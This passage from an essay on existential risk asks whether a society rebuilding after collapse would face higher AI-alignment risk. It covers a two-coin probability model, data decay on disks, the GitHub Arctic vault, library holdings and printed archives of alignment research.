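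MacAskill's basic formula therefore does not apply to an earlier collapse, but his arguments about whether *p*₂ is higher than *p* still do. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, by forum user Arepo, was designed for this kind of case. It treats the present time of perils, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945, as a separate state from later ones, so users can give those their own level of risk. A society would usually pass through a pre-industrial or early industrial stage before reaching a later time of perils. It might skip that stage if a shock destroyed most modern technology but left the nuclear arsenals and a fair amount of industry.

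A related essay, *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, argues that each civilization will have a harder time than the last because its predecessors have used up the easy resources. It assumes a 1% to 2% yearly risk of a catastrophe short of extinction, or roughly 20% to 35% over two decades. If such a catastrophe lowered humanity's chance of a flourishing long-term future by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be 2 to 3.5 points, more than in MacAskill's main example. The yearly risk is a guess, and most catastrophes would probably fall well short of a global collapse.

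### Would a second attempt be riskier?

MacAskill expects *p*₂ to be higher than *p*. After a collapse, governments might be worse, and fuel and other resources might be scarcer. Survivors might also inherit dangerous technologies without the habits and rules that had kept them under control. More personally, he thinks the present world is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If so, a new society drawn at random would probably do worse. If *p* is 5%, *p*₂ is 20% and the chance of a setback is 10%, the extra risk is about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the original risk.

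The weakness of that last argument is that we have no other civilization to compare ours with, so we cannot tell whether ours is handling AI unusually well or unusually badly. People who think it is doing badly should expect a second society to do better.

The catastrophe might also make a second attempt go better by serving as a warning, although the memory could fade long before anyone made advanced chips again. Survivors might keep some record of what went wrong. One commenter pointed out that a new society could design its institutions after seeing how ours had failed, without having to fight the interests that now keep ours in place. Another thought that later governments would know early on that AI was possible and could prepare for it in a way that ours did not.

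These considerations don't settle whether *p*₂ would be above or below *p*. Depleted resources are the most predictable difference, but they would mainly make a society poorer and slow its development, and a poorer society would not obviously build AI less carefully. Rivalry between governments seems more important, and it could be milder or more intense after a collapse.

### Two coins

The most serious objection in the comments is that surviving the first attempt may itself show that the second would be safe. Suppose there are two coins, and for each, heads means survival and tails means catastrophe. One is fair. The other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

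Before the first toss, the chance of tails is 50% for either coin. If the fair coin lands heads, the chance of tails on the next toss is still 50%. If the double-sided coin lands heads, it must have two heads, so it can never land tails. Over two tosses, the fair coin has a 75% chance of landing tails at least once, and the double-sided coin only 50%.

Alignment could be like the double-sided coin. Current methods may work if developers use enough data, or they may be bound to fail, and we don't know which. If people built advanced AI and survived, they would have learned that the methods work. The same methods would work again after a collapse, even if everyone had forgotten the first success.

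Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws a similar distinction between risk and uncertainty in estimates of AI doom. The two can also be mixed, as another commenter pointed out. Someone might be 80% confident that alignment is easy, with a 2% chance of catastrophe per attempt, and 20% confident that it is hard, with a 42% chance. The first attempt then has a risk of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42%, or 10%. Survival makes the easy case more likely, raising it from 80% to about 87%, and the risk of the second attempt falls to 7.2%. In general,

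*p*₂ = *p* − *V* / (1 − *p*)

where *V* is the variance of the possible risks, a measure of how far apart they are.

| View of alignment | First risk | Second risk, after surviving the first | Extra risk if *q* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure chance, like the fair coin | 10% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| Probably easy, possibly hard | 10% | 7.2% | 0.6 points |
| A fixed fact, like the double-sided coin | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

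People in the discussion accepted that this lowers the risk of a second attempt. One added that engineered pandemics depend more on chance, because somebody has to decide to release one, so avoiding them once is less reassuring.

The objection is limited because survival is also evidence that the first society was unusually careful or competent, qualities its successors would not inherit. The successors might also face a different alignment problem. If alignment turned out to be easy for models trained on huge amounts of human writing, a society that had lost most of that writing might have to train its AI in some other way. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* also asks whether one success would settle the matter even without a collapse, since people would keep building more capable systems and might have to solve alignment again for each.

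For a collapse before advanced AI, the objection offers no comfort at all, because nobody would have tossed the coin yet.

### Disks, chips and model weights

The danger of a second attempt also depends on what its builders would know about alignment. MacAskill expects them to know little, because most of the research exists only as digital files and as the tacit knowledge of a few specialists. In a collapse that killed 90% to 99% of people, most of those specialists would die and the rest would be busy surviving.

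Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away when they have no power, so consumer models may start to lose data within a few years. Hard disks keep their magnetic patterns for longer, but their moving parts seize up. TechSpot reports that about 20% of the 1990s hard drives that the storage company Iron Mountain handles for the music industry are now unreadable, including some that were stored correctly. If a fifth failed every 30 years, half would still work after about 90 years and a tenth after about 300. Drives in abandoned buildings would fail sooner, and failures probably become more frequent with age.

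One commenter was more hopeful because digital files are easy to copy. A file can outlast any disk if people keep moving it to new ones. This works as long as somebody can still make or find storage devices, so it suits a collapse that only damages industry. After a fall to pre-industrial farming, the number of copies would hardly matter. A file on a million hard disks might still be intact on thousands of them a century later, but readers would need a working computer, the right connectors and the right software.

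The same applies to trained models. Companies have released the weights, or parameters, of many models for anyone to download. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, which one solar panel could power. In the first years after a collapse, survivors could use such a model to learn how to purify water, make soap or rewind a generator, and unlike a book, it could answer follow-up questions. It would also make mistakes, and some, such as a wrong dose of medicine, could kill someone, so survivors would do well to check its advice against printed books where they had them.

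The most lasting contribution of an AI running on surviving laptops might be what people copied from it onto paper while the laptops still worked. Another commenter suggested that if collapse followed superintelligent AI, survivors could ask the AI how to preserve it, move its weights to longer-lasting storage and learn the minimum needed to keep a few machines running. This seems plausible if a region keeps its power supply and some engineers. MacAskill thinks that if the electricity is off for decades, there is very little chance anyone could switch the old systems back on, because the hardware would have decayed and some software needs authorization from a remote server to start.

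### The vault in Svalbard

GitHub, a company that hosts much of the world's software code, has made the best-known attempt to store such knowledge for a thousand years. On 2 February 2020 it copied every active public project on its site. The copy holds 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, about 250 metres down in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, a Norwegian island group in the Arctic (Grad 2020, *Buried GitHub archival storage to last 1,000 years*).

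Most of the film is practically unreadable without a computer. PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* reports that each reel has 65,000 frames, nearly all of them filled with QR codes. Boing Boing's *Code Vault* (2021) gives 8.8 million dots per code. A person who wrote down one dot a second for ten hours a day would need about eight months to copy just one of the roughly 12 million frames, and would then have to decode and decompress it by hand. The guide on the reels describes doing this without computers as "very tedious and difficult".

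GitHub added the Tech Tree for readers without computers. It is mostly plain text that people could read through a strong lens, and it covers software, microprocessors, electronics and some pre-industrial technologies. According to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022), the vault also has the full text of Wikipedia and a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish. After 5,000 years people might not read any of these languages, though having the same text in five of them would help anyone trying to decipher them. But nobody wrote the works in the Tech Tree for readers in the distant future. Jon Evans, who founded GitHub's archive programme, describes it in Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* as "not so much a guide as a collection of resources".

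The vault would be of limited help with AI. GitHub made its copy in 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3, so the vault lacks most of the research on aligning large language models. It should contain code for the transformer, the 2017 design that most such models use. It probably contains few trained models, because GitHub left out non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes except in popular projects, and model weights are usually far larger.

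At the same density, a modern model with a trillion weights, or two terabytes of data, would fill only 18 reels of the film. GitHub is also working with Microsoft on storing data in quartz glass, which GitHub (2020) expects to last tens of thousands of years. The two companies have already stored 6,000 popular projects this way. MacAskill objects that reading the glass takes a special microscope and a machine-learning decoder, which a collapsed society is unlikely to have.

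Survivors would also have to find the archive. Whalers reached Svalbard under sail in the seventeenth century, so a farming society with good ships could get there if it knew what was in the mine. Some of the most-used code is easier to reach because GitHub gave film copies to libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford (GitHub, 2020).

### Libraries and printed archives

Paper books can be read without equipment. Rodriguez counts about 900,000 libraries in countries without nuclear weapons, about 700,000 of which are in countries that also have no nuclear-armed ally. Many books would burn or rot within decades, so the 80,000 libraries she counts in countries with very dry regions matter most in the long run. She expects these to be enough for some survivors to relearn hygiene, crop rotation and basic physics and chemistry.

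Those 80,000 libraries would be much less useful for rebuilding AI. If one in a thousand owned a textbook on neural networks, there would be 80 such books, and some might be decades out of date. Most AI research papers have never been in a library except as digital files.

People have considered a deliberate printed archive before. Rodriguez retells a story from Ord's book about James Conant, the president of Harvard, who watched the first atomic test in 1945 and briefly thought it had set fire to the atmosphere. After the war he asked Harvard's chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the record of civilization and burying ten copies around the country. Metcalf planned for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They gave up the idea because it might cause panic if the public found out, and because university towns that escaped the bombs would probably still have their libraries.

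An archive of alignment research could be far smaller. When a commenter asked whether somebody should print the main papers and store them safely, MacAskill replied that it would cost very little and might do a lot of good. A thousand papers of 20 pages each would fill 40 thick volumes. At five cents a page, a set would cost about $1,000 to print, and sets for a thousand libraries would cost about $1 million. MacAskill recommends acid-free paper and microfilm, which can last for centuries in decent conditions, and etched metal, which could last longer. Survivors could read all of them with simple tools.

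Another commenter doubted that archives would make much difference, because recovery from a 100-year setback might take less than a century, and many books and hard drives would still be usable. That is reasonable for a mild collapse, but if people returned to hunting and gathering, ordinary books would be gone long before anyone needed them. Only copies on metal, glass or well-kept film would have much chance of surviving.

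### A small book about AI

The same commenter thought that the most important ideas behind AI would fit in a small book, if its readers were willing to do a lot of tedious work. The paper that introduced the transformer is 15 pages long, and a few hundred lines of code can train a small language model. But that code relies on millions of lines written by other people, and a book would leave out much of what engineers learn by watching large training runs fail.

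It would also leave out the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, mostly from the internet. If survivors recovered a million different books of 80,000 words each, they would have 80 billion words, or about half a per cent of that amount. They would have to write far more text, find ways to train models on less, or recover data from the old disks.

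The reader who told MacAskill that people would search hard for lost knowledge thought they might even decipher old hard drives. A society close to advanced AI would have the microscopes and computers to attempt this. Data on the disks might be unrecoverable after several centuries, but records on film and glass could still be recovered.

The time a book could save depends on hardware. With the best recent algorithms, survivors might manage with chips like those of 2008 instead of 2020. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every five years, that would bring advanced AI forward by about 30 years, which is a large saving after a mild collapse but a small part of a delay lasting centuries.

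The risk could depend as much on when people found the book as on its contents. If they had it before they made their first chips, they could build weak AI systems early and improve them as the chips improved, with decades to learn how such systems go wrong. If they found the algorithms only after they had powerful computers, they might go from almost no AI to advanced AI in a few years. Archives that only a computer can read, such as most of the Svalbard film, make a late discovery more likely.

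A commenter argued that how much alignment knowledge is lost matters less than how much is lost relative to knowledge of how to build AI, so the worst outcome would be to remember how to build AI but forget how to align it. The commenter also wondered whether remembering how to build AI might help with safety, since researchers need capable systems to test their methods on. Another commenter expected the two kinds of knowledge to return together, because some of today's alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by reward), also make AI more capable. That may be true of the basic techniques, but warnings about particular failures are less likely to return this way, and without them a new society could learn about those failures only by repeating them.

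Surviving model weights would change the second attempt more than any book. Producing a million words or parts of words with a trillion-weight model takes about 2 × 10^18 operations. This report uses 10^26 operations as a guide to training a very capable model in 2026, which is about 50 million times as many. A society could therefore run an inherited model long before it could train one, provided it had enough memory to hold the weights. If the model was well aligned, its new owners would have a capable adviser and a working example of successful alignment. But they would have to trust a system whose makers had been dead for centuries, with few experts of their own to check it.
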